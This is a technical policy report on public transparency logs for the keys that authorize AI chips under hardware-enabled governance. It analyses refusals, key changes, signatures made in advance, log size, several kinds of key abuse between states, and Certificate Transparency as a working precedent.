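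Using multiple logs can keep a single obstructive operator from stopping the chips. If chips accept a proof from any one of three logs, all three operators must fail before the chips stop. But one dishonest operator could then hide an authorization, unless witnesses prevented it, and monitors would have to read all three logs. If chips require proofs from two of the three, it takes two operators either to hide an entry or to stop the chips. The logs would also need separate groups of witnesses, because otherwise the absence of the same six witnesses would stop all three logs.

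Early logging looks like the best of these remedies for weekly authorizations, because no chip has to run on an authorization that the public can't see. Multiple logs would complement it, since early logging doesn't protect against an operator who refuses entries week after week.

### Turning silence into an entry

A log of weekly authorizations could record missing signatures by giving each key holder one slot per week. Each holder would post a signed approval, refusal or abstention by a fixed time, such as noon on Wednesday. The approval would be the authorization itself. After the deadline, the operator would add a closing entry that names every holder whose slot is empty. No published proposal for AI chips includes such slots, but they suit Buterin's weekly scheme. For flexHEG rules, a slot could open before each expiry date and contain the hash of the proposed ruleset, so that a refusal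 identifies exactly which ruleset was refused.

The chips count only approvals, so an abstention has the same effect on them as a refusal. Abstaining lets a holder that takes no position show that it is still present and able to act. Holders should sign refusals and abstentions with a second key, so that they can refuse without taking the authorization key out of secure storage and can report the authorization key if it is lost.

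A treaty could oblige the holders to fill their slots, and technical measures could add weaker pressure. Every message could carry the week's number and a running count of that holder's entries, and chips could reject approvals in which the two numbers differ. Witnesses, who already check sequence numbers in the system that Syta and colleagues describe, could catch a false count. A holder who had skipped a week would have to fill the gap before approving anything again. This would put no pressure on a holder who never intended to approve anything again, and it would penalize chip owners when a holder kept poor records.

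An empty slot shows that no message reached the log in time. It does not show why, and at least five causes look the same:

| Why the slot is empty | What might reveal the cause |
|---|---|
| The holder refuses but won't say so | The holder keeps signing other messages without difficulty |
| An outage stopped the holder from posting | A late entry with an explanation, which the holder could invent |
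| The holder has lost the authorization key | A report signed with the second key, or failure to sign a test message |
| Someone is coercing the holder | Probably nothing in the log, since a coerced message looks like a free one |
| The operator rejected the entry | Copies of the message held by witnesses or other logs |

Blockchain researchers have met the same problem, because a blockchain can stall when too many of the computers that vote on new blocks fall silent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of a widely used voting method called Tendermint, explains that nobody can distinguish a vote that a participant withheld from one that the network lost. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows that it is sometimes still possible to produce a "certificate of guilt", a message that could not exist if the accused participant were honest, but only under assumptions about how quickly the network delivers messages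 and how many participants are dishonest.

*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) proves one such limit. Suppose half the participants are dishonest and claim that they received nothing from the other half. Each side then blames the other for the silence, and an outsider who asks both finds their accounts equally plausible. The theorem applies whenever half or more of the participants may be dishonest, even if the network is reliable and everyone can use a trusted timestamping service.

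A key holder may claim to have sent an approval that the log operator claims never arrived. To settle this, holders could send every message to all the witnesses as well as to the operator. If most witnesses have the message but the log does not, the operator is probably at fault. If most witnesses don't have it, the holder probably never sent it, provided that more than half of the witnesses are honest and the network was working.

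A single missed week would still be weak evidence. *SoK* describes a method that divides a long period into groups of voting rounds and blames a participant only if most records implicate it in more than a set fraction of the groups. Monitors could apply a similar rule to several months of weekly slots. This would make a temporary outage a less plausible excuse, but it could not distinguish stubborn refusal from coercion or a lost key.

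### Requests for per-chip licences

Each chip needs a new licence whenever its allowance runs out or its power comes back on, so per-chip licences have no common timetable. The log would therefore have to record requests, as logs do in transparent decryption. The owner would submit a signed request containing the hash of the chip's nonces, and the next tree head would establish the time of the request. The authorizer would then have to log the licences, a refusal or an abstention before a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the log operator would mark the request as unanswered. No chip proposal includes such a procedure.

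The deadline should be short, perhaps a few hours, because one of Petrie's chips can do nothing after a restart until its licences arrive. Deadlines also depend on accurate timestamps. In the system Syta and colleagues describe, witnesses can refuse to countersign a time that differs from their own by minutes or hours, which would limit how far an operator could misstate when a request arrived.

Petrie's blocks hold no private key to sign their nonces, so nobody can tell from a nonce whether a real chip produced it. Anyone could send in thousands of invented nonces and then complain that the authorizer had ignored them. Requiring a registered chip owner to sign each request would at least make someone answerable for it.

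An authorizer could also disguise a refusal. Petrie points out that a chip's calculations go wrong if any part stops working, so an authorizer could license 950 of a chip's 1,000 blocks, leave the owner with a useless chip, and blame a technical error. A single logged answer should therefore cover all of a chip's nonces and state how many it licenses.

How much an unanswered request matters depends on the quorum. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that all or most of a set of governments must sign, in which case a few governments can disable a device by not responding. Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring a licence from only one of several major states. Most of those states could then ignore a request without effect, so a monitor would look for requests that none of them had answered.

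### Changing the keys

Petrie fixes the public keys in silicon partly so that no one can set up a chip with the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. The log would therefore need only one entry per batch, made before production, giving the batch's public key and the number of chips. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Inspectors could at the same time compare the key in the silicon with the one in the log.

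A log could help with stolen keys if witnesses rejected every authorization signed with a key after its holder had reported it stolen. A false report would stop the chips, but a holder whose signature is essential can stop them anyway by refusing to sign. The larger problem is that after a report the chips would never run again unless they also carried a spare key. Petrie allows for more than one public key in each block, but he does not discuss keeping one in reserve.

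The list of witnesses' keys would also go out of date. Syta and colleagues assume that a list stays valid for three years or more and is then replaced by a software update, but a list fixed in silicon has to last as long as the chip. With a quorum of 10 out of 15, the chips could keep working after five witnesses left. Any one of the remaining ten could then stop the chips, and a sixth departure would stop them permanently.

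FlexHEGs have the opposite problem, because the update procedure in *Technical Options* can replace the list of signers. For example, suppose a chip accepts updates signed by three of five holders, A to E. Holders A, B and C sign an update that removes D and E from the list and lowers the quorum to two. The chip checks the signatures against its old list, finds three valid ones and installs the update. After that, any two of A, B and C can approve any update, and the chip no longer accepts signatures from D and E.

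Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others, such as a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a set range. A change of signers belongs in the strictest class. The chip should detect such a change by comparing the old and new lists of signers, since the people proposing an update could mislabel it.

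A useful log entry for a change of signers would state the old and new lists of signers, the old and new quorums, and the starting date in readable form. If the log held only the update's hash, monitors would have to search a large piece of software to find the change. The chip should reject the update if the software's list differs from the one in the entry. It should also reject a change that has not been in the log for a minimum time, such as 30 days. To prove that enough time had passed, the owner could supply a witnessed tree head that includes the announcement, a second one dated at least 30 days later, and a consistency proof between them.

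None of the proposals uses this check for key changes, but *Technical Options* contains a similar one for data, meant to stop owners from splitting a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under a limit on computation. Outside data could be admissible only if its hash had appeared in a public blockchain some months earlier, so the results of one run could not feed straight into the next.

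The delay would give D and E, and everyone else, time to object before the change took effect. It should apply only to changes to the list of signers and the quorum. Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEG versions to expire after perhaps a month so that engineers can fix faults quickly, and a 30-day wait for every update would prevent quick fixes.

The old quorum should have to approve any new key, as it does in the published algorithm. The new key's owner should also sign the entry to prove they hold the matching private key. Syta and colleagues require this proof from everyone who joins a collective signature, because a participant could otherwise choose a public key that lets them fake the participation of others. For chip authorizations, the proof would also catch a mistyped key, which would permanently block approval under a unanimity rule.

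If a key change needs a signature from every old key, losing one key blocks any further change. The remaining holders would need a way to replace the lost key without its signature, but they could abuse it to expel a colleague by falsely claiming that the colleague's key was lost. The notice period offers a defence, because the chips would cancel the replacement if the supposedly lost key signed an objection before the period ended. The holder would have to be able to submit the objection to more than one log, so that a single log operator could not hide it. No chip proposal describes such a procedure.

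A chip that never receives the change would keep accepting the old signers' signatures. *Technical Options* includes a remedy for outdated rules that would also work here. Each licence states the lowest software version it covers, and a chip running an older version stops until its owner installs the update.

### Signatures made in advance

The date in an authorization shows when it is valid, not when somebody signed it. Three key holders could spend an afternoon signing the next 104 weekly authorizations, store them privately, and later announce a two-year pause. This is easy with device-independent authorizations, because everything in them, including the date, is known in advance. A licence tied to a random nonce is safer, because the authorizer cannot sign it until the chip generates the nonce. Petrie also describes a block that makes its nonces from a fixed identifier and a counter.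 Those nonces are predictable, so an authorizer could sign licences for them years ahead.

Requiring a log entry would stop people from using stored signatures secretly, but not from using them openly. During a pause, a thief or an official who opposed the pause could publish the stored authorizations one by one. Every chip in the world would accept them, even though all three bodies were publicly refusing.

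The remedy is to require each message to contain a value that nobody could have known earlier. This could be a recent tree head or the output of a public randomness service, such as the beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. If the value must be less than a week old when the authorized period begins, signatures made in advance soon become unusable. Together with the inclusion proof, the value shows that the key holder signed after the value was published and before the message was logged. No published chip proposal includes this requirement.

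A root alone might be too predictable. In a log with only three entries a week, three colluding key holders could agree on all the entries for the coming years and calculate the roots in advance. The message should therefore also include a hash of the witnesses' countersignatures, which the key holders cannot calculate if at least one witness is honest. Syta and colleagues warn that whoever controls a randomness service could also choose or foresee its numbers, and suggest mixing in random values from the witnesses.

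With this protection, key holders could not sign a month of authorizations before a holiday or maintenance on the secure hardware, because the chips could not distinguish these from authorizations signed in advance for a corrupt purpose. Each body would need someone able to sign every week. A holder could still hand over a copy of the private key, and the recipient could sign new messages with it. Only the log requirement would make those signatures public.

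### How large the log would be

Size is not a concern for device-independent authorizations. Three signatures a week add up to 780 entries in five years. An inclusion proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, which is half the size of ten ordinary countersignatures. If each entry is 200 bytes, a monitor could keep the entire five-year log in a 156-kilobyte file. A closing entry each week would raise the total to 1,040 entries and the longest proof to 11 hashes.

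In a footnote, Petrie estimates the number of licences needed to cover every circuit, to show that random nonces are very unlikely to repeat. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years, and gives the result as about 36 trillion. Those factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. The printed figure would fit the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses elsewhere. The discrepancy does not affect his conclusion, because with 128-bit nonces the chance of a match is negligible for either number.

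The larger number of entries makes little difference to the length of a proof, which grows from 42 hashes to 46. The main difficulty is volume. Even with the smaller number, the operator would have to add about 23,000 entries per second, and the leaf hashes alone would fill about 117 terabytes after five years. The owner of each chip would have to deliver 1,000 proofs, or 1.3 megabytes, at every renewal.

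Batching would remove most of this burden. The authorizer could put all the licences for one chip into a small tree and log only the tree's root. It could go further and combine the licences for all million chips every 12 hours, logging a single root for them all.

| What the log holds after five years | Entries in the log | Hashes per proof | Bytes per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weekly signatures for all chips | 780 | 10 | 320 |
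| Every licence, 1,000 blocks per chip | 3.65 trillion | 42 | 1,344 |
| Every licence, 10,000 blocks per chip | 36.5 trillion | 46 | 1,472 |
| One root per chip and renewal, 1,000 blocks | 3.65 billion | 10 + 32 | 1,344 |
| One root per 12 hours for all chips, 1,000 blocks | 3,650 | 30 + 12 | 1,344 |

Batching leaves the proofs the same length, because each block still has to connect its own licence to the root of the log. But it shrinks the log by a factor of a billion, and one signature on the root of a batch can replace a billion separate ones. If the licences for one chip sit together in the tree, all its blocks share the upper 32 hashes, so the owner needs to send those hashes only once, which cuts the data delivered to the chip from 1.3 megabytes to about 0.3.

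Batches also suit countersigning by witnesses. Syta and colleagues say it works best for periodic or batched statements, because the witnesses must communicate before each statement takes effect. But a chip that restarts just after a batch closes would have to wait up to 12 hours for the next one. Hourly batches would shorten the wait and still produce only 43,800 entries in five years.

The drawback is that monitors cannot tell from a root what is in the batch. An authorizer could log the root but keep the licences private, and monitors would not see which chips had received them. Witnesses would therefore have to refuse to countersign a batch until they had a full copy to pass on to monitors. At 16 bytes per nonce, each 12-hour batch would be at least 16 gigabytes, which a well-funded organisation could manage but which would be a real expense for a volunteer.

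## Threat analysis: which kinds of misuse would leave a trace

Suppose the stricter kind of log exists, so that chips run only on authorizations it contains, key holders have to answer by a deadline, and witnesses prevent a split view. People could still abuse the keys, or get around them, in at least nine ways. For each one, it matters whether the log would contain an entry, whether the entry would name the responsible party, and whether a reader could distinguish the abuse from legitimate use.

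### Signatures that should not exist

The log would work best against secret authorization during a declared pause. In the earlier example of a military data centre secretly exempted from a pause, the key holders could not hide the authorization, because the chips would reject it unless it was in the log. The signatures would show which keys were used, and any authorization for a paused week would contradict the announcement, whatever the signers' motives. The log would also expose a state that extends an old ruleset for its own chips after everyone has agreed on a stricter one.

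Readers would find this harder if the pause exempted some users, such as hospitals, because they would have to find out what the data centre does. Some signature schemes also merge a quorum's signatures into one that does not show which members signed, so a log meant to assign responsibility should not use them.

A thief who uses a stolen key also has to log the authorization. The entry names the key's owner instead of the thief, but the owner can recognize a signature they did not make. If the owner refused to sign that week, anyone could see the conflicting refusal and approval in the log. Outsiders still could not tell whether the owner was lying, since an official who had signed improperly could blame a thief. If authorizations take effect as soon as they enter the log, the chips may run for a week before anyone reacts. Logging authorizations early would give the owner time to report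 the theft before any chip ran on the false one.

A coerced holder really does sign, so the log shows the victim as the responsible party. A holder could arrange in advance that a certain phrase in the message means duress, but the coercer may know about the arrangement. Requiring a quorum probably helps more, because the coercer then has to reach several holders. Otherwise the evidence has to come from people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six ways of checking compliance, and these might also reveal coercion. They rate the effectiveness of both as unclear, because it depends on how loyal the accomplices are and how well they lie.

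Key holders can also follow every procedure and still approve a rule that goes beyond the scheme's purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The other states might agree to it out of political hostility, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The log would show the rule, its date and its signers. But the entry would have the same form as one for a genuine safety rule, and no signer would have a reason to complain. Someone outside the quorum would have to read the rule and work out whom it harms, which is possible only if the log contains readable text, not just a hash.

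Aarne and Petrie consider letting today's rules restrict future ones, so that chips would reject certain abuses. They doubt that anyone could write a technically precise version of a principle such as "do not disadvantage particular states". A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to build. It would keep the mandate from growing, but it would also block new restrictions when evidence of a new danger appears.

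### Refusals

If an authorizer denies per-chip licences to one country or company, and the requests and answers are in the log, everyone can see the refusals and who made them. However, authorizers can have good reasons to refuse. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that claims to have lost some chips, which other states suspect are in a secret data centre. Verifiably denying licences to the missing chips would help restore confidence. A licence refused for a missing chip looks the same in the log as one refused to a government's critic.

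Comparing many requests can reveal a pattern. If an authorizer refuses 12 of 20 requests from companies in one country and 3 of 80 from everywhere else, the refusal rates are 60 percent and about 4 percent. That difference needs an explanation, which could be that the companies behind the 12 refused requests failed a safety check. An authorizer could avoid the comparison by refusing to register a company as a chip owner, because the company could then never make a request. The log would therefore have to cover registrations too.

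A region lock lets a chip run only if the chip can show that it is close enough to an authorized server. This design would leave even less to compare, because the authority can exclude a country by not placing a server nearby, without refusing any request.

A key holder might also withhold a signature to gain leverage in a negotiation. The log would show the missing signature, and if the holder signed soon after winning a concession in an unrelated dispute, readers could suspect a connection. Aarne and Petrie note that requiring only a majority to extend existing rules does not fully solve this problem. With three major blocs, two could together block the extension and make demands of the third. They also mention the argument that such leverage might be useful for securing safer AI or a fairer distribution of its benefits, so people might disagree about whether a refusal was an abuse even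 if they knew the exact reason for it.

### A state that blocks a repair

In the most dangerous refusal described in *International Security Applications*, a state secretly discovers a vulnerability affecting a very large number of chips, uses it to escape the rules, and then refuses to sign any update that would repair it. It is then the only state the rules do not bind. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic action to stop it from gaining too much power. Even the possibility of this happening could make agreements based on binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

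Suppose five states, A to E, must all sign a new ruleset, but any three can extend the old one. The current rules expire on 31 March. State E finds a vulnerability in January and keeps signing as usual, so the log looks no different. In February, engineers in state A find the same vulnerability, and A proposes a new ruleset to fix it. The log now contains the hash of the proposal, approvals from A, B, C and D, and either a refusal from E or an empty slot where E's signature would go. At the end of March, three states extend the old rules to keep their chips running, and the vulnerability remains.

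The log would show which update E blocked, when E blocked it, and that the other four had approved it, so E could not later claim that the repair had lacked support. But the log would not show whether E knew about the vulnerability or was using it. The chips that E has freed from the rules no longer need authorizations, and E can avoid suspicion by installing each extension on its other chips.

E could also give plausible reasons for refusing. The repair is new software for its AI chips, written by a rival, and a careful government would want to check it for backdoors. E might also object to other changes in the same update, but the other states could remove that objection by proposing the repair on its own. If E still refused months later, its claim to be reviewing the software would become less believable, but nobody could disprove it from the log.

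Publishing the repair would also let an attacker compare the old and new software and locate the vulnerability before most chips had installed the update. The log would therefore have to contain only a hash at first. The public would know that E had blocked something, but could not check whether it was a genuine repair or a new restriction that A had presented as one.

Extending the rules would also make it harder to detect that state E had escaped them. Without an extension, every chip that obeyed the scheme would stop or fall back on restricted use on 31 March. If a large AI data centre in E was still training models in April, other states would have strong evidence of a violation. Ansari notes that electricity use and infrared images can help detect large data centres, though power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. With an extension, E's data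 centres could be running legitimately. The other states would have to choose between keeping their own chips on and making E's violation easier to see.

Aarne and Petrie think agreements based only on verification would be less vulnerable to this kind of one-sided failure. If one state breaks such an agreement, the others can abandon it immediately, whereas under binding rules they would first have to find a way to free their own chips. A log would not solve this problem, though it might help other states become suspicious sooner. They might also mistake an honest refusal for the start of an attempt to gain an advantage.

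### Abuses that never reach the log

Copying a private key does not create a signature, so it leaves no entry in the log. An employee who copies a key could keep it for years and use it when a false authorization was most valuable. Until then, the log would look the same as if the key were safe. Changing keys regularly would limit how long the copy remained useful, but this is not possible for chips with the public key built into their wiring, such as Petrie's.

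The log also contains no information about chips outside the scheme, which could include those made before the requirement began, those a state secretly manufactures without the check, and those from companies that never join. If someone defeats the check inside a chip, the log will not show what that chip does either.

Smuggled chips that required licences would still need them, but somebody could request the licences under a false name, and the log would then contain a valid licence with the wrong owner. According to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

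A licence also does not show who is using a chip. The Standard quotes an investor's example of chips that could be held legally in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen used them over the internet, a loophole the US government has since moved to close. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones, and suggest intelligence work and whistleblowers as sources of evidence.

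### A second key hidden in the chip

A dispute between China and Nvidia shows how hard it is to prove that a chip has no hidden controls. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, developed to comply with US export restrictions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

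Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that chips should never have such controls. Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring customers. The United States had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks before the summons, and the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more.

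The regulator's suspicion had some basis in American policy proposals. Congressman Bill Foster had told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. His plan is not evidence that the H20 already had such a control, though Nvidia's denial doesn't prove that it lacked one. *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (Yicai, 2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", but it is hard to see what materials could have settled the question.

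A public log cannot rule out that a chip has a hidden key or that someone is using it. Suppose a chip has a disclosed public key, P, and accepts messages signed with P's private key only if they are in the log. It might also contain a hidden key, Q, and a circuit that accepts messages signed with Q's private key without checking the log. Only messages signed with P's private key have to appear in the log, so the log could be identical whether the chip lacks Q, Q exists but nobody has used it, or the manufacturer secretly uses Q every week.

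Ordinary testing would probably also miss the hidden key, Q. The chip would behave normally until it received a message with a valid signature for Q, which testers could not forge. Depending on the circuit, Q could be used to keep chips running during a pause or to shut down a rival's chips in a crisis.

The evidence therefore has to come from the hardware and its design. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and taking detailed images of at least some of them. If a manufacturer has altered n chips and inspectors sample a fraction p of all chips, the probability of selecting at least one altered chip is:

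1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors sample one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered chips. If only 100 chips are altered, the chance falls to just under 10 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would require sampling about 3 percent of all chips. The inspectors would also have to recognize the alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem.

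Sampling would not help if the approved design contained the hidden key, because every chip would match that design. Aarne and Petrie note past speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and think similar weaknesses in physical protections could be even harder to find. They suggest that rival states could design the hardware together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each of two rival blocs could supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

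Using two processors would protect against a hidden key that keeps chips running, because the other bloc's processor would not agree. It would not protect against a hidden kill switch, because a bloc could design its own processor to disagree on command, which would lock the device.

A log could still make a false denial riskier. The manufacturer could log a signed statement listing every public key in the chip. If inspectors later found another key in the chip, they would have proof that the statement was false.

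Nvidia's objection also applies to controls that the manufacturer discloses. Nvidia argues in its blog post that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. A log could help with Nvidia's concern about controls that work without the user's knowledge, but it would not make the authorization key harder to steal.

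The following table assumes that chips reject unlogged authorizations and that key holders must log their refusals.

| Abuse | Would the log record it? | Would it name the responsible party? | Could readers distinguish it from legitimate use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective denial of a country or company | Yes, if the owner can make a request | Yes | Sometimes, by comparing similar requests |
| Secret authorization during a pause | Yes | Yes, if each holder signs separately | Yes, unless the pause allows exemptions |
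| Use of a stolen key | Yes | No, it names the key's owner | The owner could; outsiders often could not |
| A copied key not yet used | No | No | No |
| A signature withheld as a bargaining lever | Yes | Yes | Not from the log alone |
| A coerced signature | Yes | No, it names the victim | No |
| A properly signed rule that widens the mandate | Yes | Yes | Only by judging the rule itself |
| A hidden second key | No | No | No |
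| Chips outside the scheme | No | No | No |

### Records and reasons

The central objection to logging is that it records what somebody signed, but not why. For example, when China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, it was clear who had imposed the restrictions, but their purpose was disputed. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reported that experts had suggested several motives, including support for Chinese chip makers, security concerns and bargaining with the United States. A log entry would have made the date and terms clearer, but would not have shown which explanation was right.

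Key holders could be required to publish a reason for every refusal and new rule. Aarne and Petrie recommend that any agreement explicitly limit itself to genuine threats to international security, which would give readers a standard for judging the reasons. A holder who cited a trade dispute as its reason for refusing a licence would be admitting a violation. Published reasons would also make inconsistencies easier to find. If an authorizer refused one company for not completing a safety test but licensed another that had not completed it either, the first company would have grounds to complain. However, a holder with an improper motive can usually find an acceptable reason to publish, such as State E's claim that it needed more time to review the repair.

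The reasons for some decisions depend on secret intelligence or details of a vulnerability. The key holder could put a hash of that evidence in the log and release the evidence later, much as courts sometimes unseal secret orders. The hash would prevent the holder from rewriting the evidence, but not from choosing misleading evidence. A dishonest holder could also log hashes of several contradictory files and release whichever one later looked best. The rules would have to allow only one file per decision and set a release date. If the holder still refused to release the file, everyone would see that it was overdue, but by then a company that had lost the use of its chips might no longer exist.

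A committee that controls a key could publish the minutes of its votes. These would show who objected and which alternatives the members considered, making it harder for one official to invent a justification afterwards. But members who knew the minutes would become public might make the real decision in private beforehand, and publishing their names could make them easier targets for bribery or threats. A court or inspector with the power to demand documents and question officials would have a better chance of discovering the true reason for a decision. The log would give them dates and decisions to ask about.

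### What entries reveal about chip owners

A more informative log can also harm the people and companies in it. A rival could count the chips licensed to a company to estimate the size of its fleet, and watch for new chips to measure its growth. Outages could be visible too, because chips like Petrie's need new licences whenever they restart. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that each renew their licences twice a day, and each renewal adds one entry to the log. The company would normally produce 40,000 entries a day. If it produced 55,000 one day, a rival could guess that about 15,000 chips had restarted. The same information about a military data centre could be useful to an enemy.

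Some companies already have to disclose similar information to a limited audience. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported in late 2026 that Nvidia would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool, which already covered more than 100,000 processors, would provide information for US Commerce Department audits. Companies would probably object more strongly to giving this information to their competitors.

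Replacing a chip's serial number with its hash would not offer much protection. If serial numbers had ten digits, there would be only ten billion possibilities, and a rival could calculate the hash of each one and look for matches. The authorizer should therefore combine the serial number with a long random number, r, before hashing them:

hidden entry = H(r ‖ serial number)

The chip's owner would receive the random number r and could reveal it later to prove which chip the entry concerned. Without r, outsiders could not test their guesses about which chip it was. Using a new r for every entry would also prevent them from telling whether two entries concerned the same chip. But if readers knew which entries belonged to a company, the number and timing of those entries could still reveal its activity. Combining requests from many companies into one batch would help hide this.

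A zero-knowledge proof could let readers check some facts about the hidden entries. The authorizer could prove, for example, that no licence went to a chip on the list of missing chips, or that the total number of licences was below an agreed limit. However, the proof would establish only the statement the authorizer chose or agreed to prove, and only for the data in the hidden entries. If the authorizer had recorded a company under the wrong country, a proof about that country would contain the same error.

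Hiding the entries would also make unexpected patterns harder to find. In the earlier example, the authorizer refused 12 of 20 requests from one country and 3 of 80 from elsewhere. If the log hid the countries, the public would see only 15 refusals among 100 requests. The authorizer could provide a zero-knowledge proof of the refusal rate for each country, but somebody would first have to think to ask for it. A journalist reading the full entries might notice that all the refused companies had criticized the same minister. A refused company could reveal its own entry, but it would need information about other companies to show that the authorizer had treated it differently.

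The log should always show the type of message, the signer and the period it covers. Otherwise a secret authorization during a pause could look like a refusal. For per-chip licences, the log could hide the identities of the chips and their owners from the public, while independent monitors saw the full entries under a duty of confidentiality. Those monitors could look for discrimination without exposing every company's operations. But the public would have to trust them to report what they found, and whoever appointed them could choose people unlikely to report problems.

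## Certificate logs in operation: scale, enforcement and measured monitoring

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, is the largest working test of whether people use and read a public log. It began as a response to a stolen signing key.

### The DigiNotar break-in

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site. Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that runs some of the certificate logs, compares this to a castle with 150 doors.

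In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. They used its signing key to issue hundreds of false certificates, according to *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023), a survey of transparency logs. One of these covered Google's subdomains, and the attackers used it to impersonate Gmail to selected users in Iran. Google discovered this through pinning, in which software carries a list of the keys a particular site may use. Most browsers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates.

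The false certificates had valid signatures, just as authorizations signed with a stolen chip key would. Pinning exposed one of them because Google knew which keys its own sites used, but keeping a similar list for every site on the web would be hard. In 2013, a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency so that any site's owner could look for false certificates issued for their site.

### From submission to the browser's check

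Suppose the owner of example.org orders a certificate on Monday morning. Andrew Ayer's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), a blog post by the founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, outlines what happens next:

1. The certificate authority creates a precertificate, which contains the details of the planned certificate but which browsers do not accept.
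2. The authority submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. The operator of each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry by a deadline.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate contains enough promises from logs it recognizes. If not, it shows an error page.

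The browser does not wait for log operators to add the entry to their trees and publish new tree heads, or for monitors to download the entries. Operators must add the entry within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) explains that accepting a log's promise to add the entry lets authorities issue certificates without waiting for the logs to do slow calculations.

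The delay gives attackers time to use a false certificate before it becomes public. If an attacker gets one for example.org at nine on Monday, browsers will accept it immediately, but the log operators are allowed to wait until nine on Tuesday to publish it. The attack may be over by then. If chips accepted a similar promise, a secret weekly authorization could be used for a day, or a seventh of its life, before anyone could read it.

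In practice the gap has usually been much shorter. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long Censys, a company that indexes the logs, took to find new entries in the 11 busiest logs, and found that the median delay was well within the deadline for each. But Cloudflare acknowledges that operators sometimes miss the deadline, for example when new entries arrive faster than a log can process them. An operator can slow or stop submissions to clear the backlog, but doing so may break the browsers' rules on availability.

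### Why certificate authorities log

Browsers made logging nearly universal by rejecting unlogged certificates. Chrome requires certificates issued after 30 April 2018 to come with promises from logs to include them, according to *SoK: Delegation and Revocation* (2019), and Apple also began enforcing logging that year. The main logs gained about 4.7 million entries a day from January to May 2018 and 7.8 million a day from June to late October, according to *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019). These figures count a certificate once for each log that contains it, but the timing suggests that enforcement made a large difference.

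Treitz found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave now enforce logging. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require at least two promises, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Google and Apple largely decide which logs count. Each publishes a list of recognized logs, and Firefox and Edge use Google's.

Ayer notes that certificate authorities can issue unlogged certificates without breaking the rules they must follow to stay trusted, and some customers want them for private systems, where they never need to work in a browser. The only penalty is that an unlogged certificate fails when a browser checks it. AI chips could make a similar check, which would give key holders a reason to use the log without a regulator having to catch those who don't.

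This enforcement also punishes honest mistakes. In December 2025, Ayer found that 16 certificate authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had relied on new logs that were not yet on both lists, or that older browser versions might not recognize. Google had added two of its own logs 40 days late because somebody set a timer to 70 days instead of 30. Two logs run by DigiCert, another certificate authority, were missing from Apple's list. Other logs were available, and the authorities could have avoided the problem by checking both lists. More than a week after Ayer's first public warning, only five had fixed their systems.

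This sort of mistake leaves a website showing an error page until its owner gets a new certificate, but it could stop every chip in a data centre. Chrome, Firefox and Edge limit the damage by no longer enforcing logging once they are 70 days out of date, because their lists of logs may no longer be correct. If chips followed the same rule, an owner could withhold updates for 70 days and then run them on unlogged authorizations. Without the rule, a chip with an outdated list might never run again. Keeping the same log and witnesses for many years would reduce the problem, but website logs are replaced much more often because each one usually covers only certificates that expire within a particular six months.

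### Who runs the logs, and what it costs

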